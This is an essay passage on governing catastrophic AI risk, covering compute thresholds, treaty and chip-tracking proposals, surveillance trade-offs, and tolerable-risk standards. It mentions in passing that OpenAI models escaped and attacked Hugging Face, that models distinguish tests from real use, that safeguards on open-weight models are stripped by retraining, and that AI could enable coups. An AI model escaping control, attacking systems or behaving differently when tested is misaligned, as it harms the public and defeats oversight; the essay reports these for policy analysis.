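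Much of the plan depends on computing power determining what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the two, but the models they compared differed in training compute by a factor of about a thousand. Over that range, the correlation can be very high even if models trained with equal compute differ greatly in ability. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that better methods now matter a great deal. backslashN called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because hidden projects might need less of it than planners had assumed. The reply was more measured, with an estimate that a developer would still need around 10²⁶ operations to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0, even with the latest methods. Most criminals are far from being able to do that much computation, but that will probably change before long.

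### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner explains why this matters by distinguishing two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever models are most advanced at a given time. Because these models need enormous data centres, regulators can concentrate on a few large companies, and the same approach can keep working as the models improve. A fixed-capability target is a specific ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The ability stays just as dangerous, but building a model that has it keeps getting cheaper.

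Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could monitor a few enrichment plants. Eventually, the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough, and anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect. Toner argues that the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues treats terrorist misuse as a frontier target, although it is a fixed-capability one.

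Toner still sees uses for their tools. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds the large data centres that frontier models require. Features that let chips report their location might help the United States and China verify an agreement with each other. Toner also suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two, during which defenders could prepare. If so, they and Toner disagree less than they appear to.

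A fixed training threshold fits neither kind of target well. To follow the frontier, it would have to rise as developers train larger models. To keep covering a particular ability, it would have to fall. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year:

| Years after the ability first appears | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York)? | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? |
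|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Borderline | Yes |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The tenfold lower threshold would cover models with this ability for only about two more years. Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, and many of them will be harmless. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would save work, but models with dangerous abilities would fall below it sooner.

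Legislators could instead write two rules, one for loss of control and one for misuse. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far, and expected it to catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a frontier risk such as loss of control, if size remains a reasonable guide to which models are hardest to control. The misuse rule would have to test for the dangerous ability itself, however little training had gone into the model, and could only delay that ability's spread. Toner's distinction shows that tightening the first rule won't control misuse, though it doesn't make misuse easier to regulate.

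### Whether an imperfect law beats the alternatives

Critics of AI laws often accept that the danger is real but object to the particular bill. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) replied to critics of the RAISE Act and of SB 1047, a bill with the same main features. They complained that the terms were vague, state officials had too few staff, the fines were too large for small companies and too small for large ones, and there might not be enough auditors. Salib thinks these complaints are partly right but would count against almost any law. Someone who rejects a bill for such reasons should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect a legislature to pass it.

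This is Demsetz's argument against comparing real arrangements with ideal ones, applied to legislation. It is more persuasive coming from Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation and thinks the average AI bill is much worse than these two. Salib also considered the costs, noting that the bills applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training and let them choose their own precautions.

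Salib predicted that Congress would pass no AI safety law soon, so blocking state laws would leave none. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. California and New York then passed their laws, although New York's final fines are a tenth of those Salib defended. As Salib had also predicted, the first state laws were fairly uniform, because New York copied California.

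The dispute over replacing state AI rules with federal law continues. Trump has urged Congress to override the state rules. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 not to do so without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. OpenAI published its own federal proposal that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal explains how to override state laws in far more detail than how to define thresholds, measure risks or set up independent assessors. If Congress enacted the override first, developers could be free of state rules years before federal ones were in place.

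Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes a broad override of state laws and describes his principles for legislation as a minimum. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei's view that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Zvi agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If Zvi is right, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would help but would not be nearly enough.

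Salib's case is strong against critics who would leave developers unregulated. But it assumes that the imperfect law does at least some good, and a weak law might instead reduce safety.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen. It models a creator, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, which adapts the system and sells the product. The creator first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either.

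A simplified version that includes only safety shows the mechanism. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* points costs a company (*x*²/100) million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 25 points, because adding more would cost it more than the $500,000 it receives per point, and the product ends up with 50 points.

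Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points, when it already has 50. The creator stops contributing, because it realises the specialist will then have to supply all 40 points to stay in business. The creator's profit rises from $18.75 million to $20 million, and the product becomes less safe, with 40 points instead of 50.

| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
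|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 40 from the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 50 from the creator, 100 from the specialist | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

In the paper's more hopeful result, shown in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more when both face suitable minimums. Neither would invest that much on its own, because the other would take half the revenue from its effort. Regulation lets each rely on the other to contribute.

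Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with quadratic costs, like those in the example, some weak rule on specialists backfires, provided that both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Weak rules on both companies can backfire too, but rules on the creator alone can't. California and New York regulate the creators, so their laws avoid the problem as the model describes it. The problem is more serious for proposals like Huddleston's, which would regulate what people do with AI but not its developers.

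The model makes assumptions that may not hold for catastrophic risks. It treats safety as a single quantity that the specialist can always increase, but users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. It also assumes that safer products earn more. Customers will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few will pay extra to reduce the chance of a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. If the market didn't reward this kind of safety at all, neither company would invest in it without regulation, and even a weak rule couldn't make things worse. In practice, developers do invest something in it, partly to protect their reputations, so a weak rule could still reduce safety.

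Each company in the model either meets the minimum or leaves the market. None secretly ignores the rule, so the model shows how a law can backfire even when everyone obeys it, but not how much harm a violator could do.

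## What it would take to stop every violation

If a single violator could end civilisation, a law that only makes violations rarer leaves everyone's survival to luck. Some people therefore conclude that governments should try to stop practically every violation. Governments could watch individuals so closely that nobody could prepare an attack unnoticed, or they could ban the most advanced AI development worldwide and enforce the ban through the chips and data centres that developers need.

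### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that a government might use to protect a world in which one person could cause mass destruction. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in every direction. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people check the officers for abuse.

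Bostrom calculates that if the price of surveillance fell to a hypothetical level of about $140 per person a year, governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks surveillance at that price would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

Every country would have to monitor its citizens. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to do this would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

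Bostrom does not recommend any of this. He mostly leaves the downsides out of the paper, but warns readers not to conclude that the objections are weak. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides overall.

### Missed plotters and false alarms

Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, is plotting mass destruction. Suppose that over a year the system flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented and probably generous.

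| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter, because innocent people are so much more numerous.

The false alarms are easier to deal with than the missed plotters. Spending an hour on each false alarm would take about 4,000 full-time officers. Suppose they cleared 99.9 percent of the innocent people but also let 1 percent of the flagged plotters go. About 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters would remain under suspicion, or roughly one innocent person for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. But the officers' mistakes would also raise the number of missed plotters from 80 to about 160.

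A system that stopped 99 percent of 8,000 plotters would miss 80. Stopping that many would be an enormous achievement if each plotter could destroy one city, but if each could release a pathogen that nobody could contain, missing 80 would be about as bad as missing all 8,000. To have a 90 percent chance of missing nobody, the system could overlook no more than about one plotter in 76,000, and it would have to do as well again the next year.

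AI misuse would also be hard to detect. Bostrom says interception depends on how long the preparations take and whether they look different from permitted behaviour. Someone asking an AI model for help with a pathogen looks like anyone else at a keyboard, although the laboratory work would be easier to notice. Watching people also would not stop an AI system from escaping on its own, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

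### The case for a worldwide ban

A ban on development would deal with both malicious people and AI systems that escape. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that a regime that could keep advanced AI from almost everyone could also keep it from the leading laboratories.

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Governments impose strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from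 nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues think a partial halt would not last. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. People could still use existing AI models, but developers could not train another model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, which took about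 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues normally oppose restrictions on research, but they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few for the treaty even to require monitoring. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, as much as around two years of ordinary progress.

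They think inspectors could enforce the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They would first sanction violators, and could then take stronger action to disrupt a project.

### Other proposals

The main treaty proposals differ greatly in what they would ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements. Four set limits on total training: Scher and colleagues' plan, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

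| Proposal (all 2025) | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The last two proposals would allow training runs a thousand times larger than Scher and colleagues would.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its proposal, Plan A, lets companies keep building data centres but is meant to slow improvements in training methods. A summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, explains that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check compliance. The checking equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.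 If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newer chips, because the chips would either have remote "kill switches" or be in a third country.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Existing training chips would gradually go out of use. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by some of the researchers, argues that the pause could last a decade or more because so few companies can make advanced chips. A violator could train a small model unnoticed, but going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, described it in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall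 the AI Apocalypse* as a template for a temporary stop of about ten years.

How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly training methods improved, as its supporters acknowledge. If the computation needed fell to a third every year for ten years, a task that once took 300,000 chips would take about five. Training methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers had less computing power for experiments, but the pause would not stop them from improving.

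In September, U.S. lawmakers proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence nationwide and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would also pause AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. The Senate and House versions are still in committee.

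Anthropic's Amodei wants laws that slow AI down but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, because the United States and China each seem to believe they must outpace the other (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs essay). Scher and colleagues also say the political will doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to their treaty in stages.

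### Finding a secret project

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter the monitoring system, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the first task to be manageable because inspectors can always shut a facility down, and the second because so few factories make chips. Finding hidden chips is much harder, and it gets harder as smaller facilities become dangerous.

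| Facility, in H100-equivalents | Power | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling plant for its size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. So inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody was trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone was trying to hide them, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At the same speed per chip as before, a site of 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

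*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because rogue data centres seem so hard to find. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Smugglers already get around export controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cites a report that a smuggler handled one order for 2,400 H100s, 150 times as many as Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

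The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide if it began a year before Plan A took effect. A reader commenting on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total, with 80 percent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the plan's authors adds that this does not yet allow for later detection. If China could use all those chips together, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. The group says its members disagreed about these estimates and that it remains very uncertain.

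Supporters of Plan A reply that a secret project with so few chips could not keep up with the declared projects. This is a good answer if the main danger is that a cheating country overtakes everyone else, but not if one dangerous system anywhere is enough for a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

How soon inspectors would notice a violation depends on whether they know about the site. At a known site, they can look for signs of training in the electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests this in five-minute windows and finds that most attempts at concealment fail, while those that hamper detection slow the training or make it less efficient. Even for the best-hidden runs tested, the method flags windows several times as often as its 1 percent false-alarm rate. If it flagged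 3 percent of windows, a week of training would produce about 60 alarms, compared with about 20 at a site doing no training. But inspectors can't measure the power use of a site they haven't found, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long one would stay hidden.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, is more optimistic and describes workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement. Hidden sites are still hard to find, but inspectors can enforce many useful rules without catching every violator. They need to catch every violator only when a single violation would defeat the agreement.

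### A scope that keeps widening

Robin Hanson mainly objects that a regime against dangerous AI could not stay limited to a few companies. He estimates that costs fall tenfold each year (the plausible range is threefold to thirtyfold). At that rate, a dangerous ability that cost $100 million would cost $10,000 after four years. To keep the same protection, regulators would have to watch more companies, then more countries, and eventually ordinary computers. They would also struggle to say where to stop, since no clear line separates AI from other software.

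Limiting a rule to the most advanced models may not avoid this. Hanson points out that if the rule holds those models back, the number of people able to match them rises every year. In Toner's terms, a successful ban turns a frontier target into a fixed-capability target.

Hanson also doubts that the controls would be temporary. Researchers don't seem close to knowing how to control powerful AI, and people mostly learn to control things by working with them, so a ban could delay the knowledge needed to lift it. Because many countries would have to obey the ban, enforcing it would require powers that governments have almost never given to a global body.

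Supporters of a ban accept much of this. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they fear that consumer computers would otherwise become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that inspectors can track each chip from the factory, however few chips a violation takes. Their answer is strong for new chips but weaker for chips already hidden, and their analysis leaves out consumer hardware. As for learning, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and supporters of the hardwired pause suggest internationally run scientific sites that could keep chips for training.

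Restricting research also widens the scope. One reader of AI 2040 wanted to allow only researchers with security clearance to work with advanced knowledge, and ideally to dissolve the AI laboratories and ban training new researchers. One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to such limits if people could reduce that harm. So Hanson is right that the scope would be hard to contain, although controls on research might slow the fall in costs that widens it.

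### What makes an intervention extraordinary

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, gives three signs that a government measure is extraordinary:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that officials expect but that haven't yet happened.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releasing models, for instance, falls on the developer instead of the criminal who misuses one.
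3. It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure can be extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger its justification should be. Precaution also needs a better defence if governments could reduce the danger in less restrictive ways. The essay calls export controls on chips a modest intervention and sees some value in testing models before release. But it argues that actually keeping dangerous models from spreading would require licences and limits on open-weight models, and it asks supporters to say where they would stop.

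The Panopticon meets the first two criteria more fully than any other proposal, since it would watch billions of people who had done nothing wrong. A ban on superintelligence is also precautionary, but it meets the second criterion only partly, because a developer that loses control of its own AI system is directly responsible for the harm. Whether the ban meets the third depends on how a government adopts it. A treaty that a legislature ratified, or a bill like the one in Congress, would go through the normal process.

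Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for proof could be fatal, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, which would be more intrusive than controlling those who train new models. They also say where they would stop more precisely than most, with numerical thresholds and exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, though the thresholds could change later.

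### Abuse of the power to enforce

Bostrom warns that surveillance strong enough to stop every plotter could also help a dictator put down any rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything controversial. A world government would add a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left as an example of a different way to live.

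One reader of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* objected that a permanent ban would require a government more stable than any in history, and that such a government could make its other policies permanent too. The post's author expected people to keep their democracies and freedom of speech, and compared the ban to ordinary limits on what industries and researchers may do. This comparison is convincing for inspections of large data centres, but much less so if falling costs mean that inspectors have to enter people's homes.

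*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, focuses on what the plan's monitoring would reveal. Governments could physically tap data centres and read what people asked AI systems and what the systems replied. Because nearly all business and politics in the scenario depends on AI, governments could spy on almost everything. Plan A includes private use, but according to the critique, the plan guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 H100-equivalents and allows 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection.

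The kill switches are dangerous too, because either country could use them to cripple the other's economy. The plan has no settled procedure for resolving disputes before that happens. Experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles. A government could also use a false alarm as an excuse to hurt a rival that depended more on AI.

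One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use and no ban on new open-weight models. They also argued that abuse would be more likely without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use the AI's abilities in weapons design, planning and hacking to seize power.

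Either building superintelligence or banning it could therefore lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues propose to limit the danger from a ban through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. These safeguards would help, but the governments that agree to them could abandon them once the monitoring equipment was in place.

### How bad one breach would have to be

Someone who wants to stop every violation has to believe that one breach could do irreversible damage, that nobody could contain it, and that the regime would be less dangerous than the breaches it prevents. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is *c* without the regime and *c*′ with it, and the regime adds a chance *t* of lasting tyranny. If tyranny is *w* times as bad as the catastrophe, then, leaving economic costs aside, the regime is worthwhile when

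*c* − *c*′ > *wt*

If the regime cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, people should accept up to a 12 percent chance of tyranny. If it cuts the risk only to 9 percent, they should accept no more than 2 percent. Worldwide tyranny would be vastly worse than a breach that would kill a few thousand people, so even a small chance of it would outweigh the benefit of preventing such a breach.

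Opponents can accept that a breach would do harm and still think that society could contain the damage, that determined violators would escape the regime anyway, or that the regime's power would do more harm than the violators. A reader of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* took the first view, arguing that trustworthy AI with a head start could build defences that no later hostile AI could overcome. Hanson's position also depends on how bad the danger is, since he grants that a bad enough one could justify even unreliable and damaging controls.

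Supporters of a ban don't necessarily need it to work forever. Scher and colleagues would lift theirs once researchers had a long record of success in making AI safe and governments had strong controls on misuse. If that took 20 years and ended the danger, the ban would have to keep the yearly chance of a fatal breach below about 0.5 percent to keep humanity's total risk under the 10 percent they consider unacceptable.

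## Goals for a world in which some violations are certain

Even the strictest treaty proposals would leave some risk. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that managing AI risk means making catastrophic incidents rarer and "more endurable" when they happen. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks takes a similar view of AI-assisted violence, on the grounds that people can't have the technology's benefits without accepting some risk.

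Governments can pursue this goal by preventing breaches, limiting the harm from each one, and helping people recover faster. The effects multiply, so modest improvements in all three can greatly reduce the total harm. Suppose a country suffers four serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a year, each costing $200 million a day for ten days, for a yearly loss of $8 billion. If the number of attacks, the daily cost and the recovery time each fall by 30 percent, the yearly loss falls by about two-thirds, to about $2.7 billion.

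### Planning for the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with two imagined attacks and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. An attack counts as major if it passes the threshold in California's law, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

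Casper thinks such an attack will happen eventually and sees a credible risk of one within a year or two. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has happened yet.

Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, and can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, and cut off users who keep asking about biohazards. Casper considers the best versions of these safeguards quite strong in combination. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says people have already posted about 15,000 such models on Hugging Face.

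If he is right, the worst safeguards matter more than the average. A law could require careless developers of closed models to match the safeguards of the best developers, using methods that already exist. Such a law would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so governments also need ways to limit the harm those models do.

### Tolerable risk in other industries

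British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Its usual interpretation comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

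Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death above roughly 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below about 1 in a million, it usually requires no further reduction. Between those levels, it tolerates a risk only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

This standard can be very demanding when the possible harm is large. Suppose a safety programme halves the yearly chance that AI helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, it would save 500 lives a year. At £2 million per life, roughly the figure British officials use, the benefit is £1 billion a year. Because a company can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate, it might have to spend several billion pounds.

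Nuclear regulators set targets for accidents as well as for individual deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Worldwide, five power reactors suffered severe core damage in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years combined, so the rate has been about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, two and a half times the American target.

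For large airliners, each failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a chance below about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a design has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the risk from system faults among them, which gives one in a billion per hour for each.

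A numerical target is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the flight-control software. Still, regulators with a target can tell when the safety record is worse than they planned for.

### Setting a number for AI

California and New York define how much harm makes an AI incident catastrophic, but neither sets a limit on how likely such an incident can be before a developer has to stop. In 2024, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, then use that level to help choose capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger stronger safeguards. Everyday decisions would depend on the tests, because companies can measure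 a model's abilities more reliably than the chance of a disaster.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a very powerful AI. They called this figure the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. According to a 1959 account, Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

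No such limit has general support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk from biological and chemical misuse among the things researchers still need to develop.

A few years without a catastrophe can rule out only very high risks. It would take about 30,000 years without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Airlines can gather evidence much faster because they operate tens of millions of flights a year.

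Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to count. They break an accident into steps, such as a pipe bursting and then a pump failing, and estimate each step from ordinary experience with pipes and pumps. AI developers can't do this as easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not hold in real use. Attackers also look for requests that get past safeguards, so safeguard failures aren't just chance events like a burst pipe.

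These problems make any precise figure for catastrophic AI risk doubtful. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine the specific ways a disaster could happen and the assumptions behind the estimates. That is sensible, but even a regulator who refuses to estimate the risk has to decide how much safety to require.

Part of the ALARP approach works without probabilities. British inspectors mostly ask whether a company has followed recognised good practice. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Without knowing the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for example, an inspector could have objected that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

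### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Casper estimates the gap at about six months, and on that basis he expected an open-weight model with the hacking skill of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

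Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Developers and governments can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can forecast the ability earlier, so defenders can start work before any model has it. If a delayed release adds three months to a six-month buffer and a better forecast adds nine, defenders have 18 months to prepare.

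OpenAI made a forecast of this kind in early 2025, when it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had begun. The *Singapore Consensus* now reports that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Much of this buffer may already be gone, although a model that answers questions well can't necessarily guide a novice through laboratory work.

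Toner would use the time to help the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. She would prepare for biological attacks by expanding the screening of DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these measures as a sketch and says experts in each field would choose better ones.

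Only some of these measures can be finished within a short buffer. A government can buy masks in a few months. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Replacing old control systems in power stations can take many years. A three-month buffer is therefore useful mainly to defenders who started preparing before it began.

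Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then fell while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But the decline came only after decades of deaths, and societies may have much less time to adapt to AI. Toner also warns that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end a buffer early.

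### Finding flaws and fixing them

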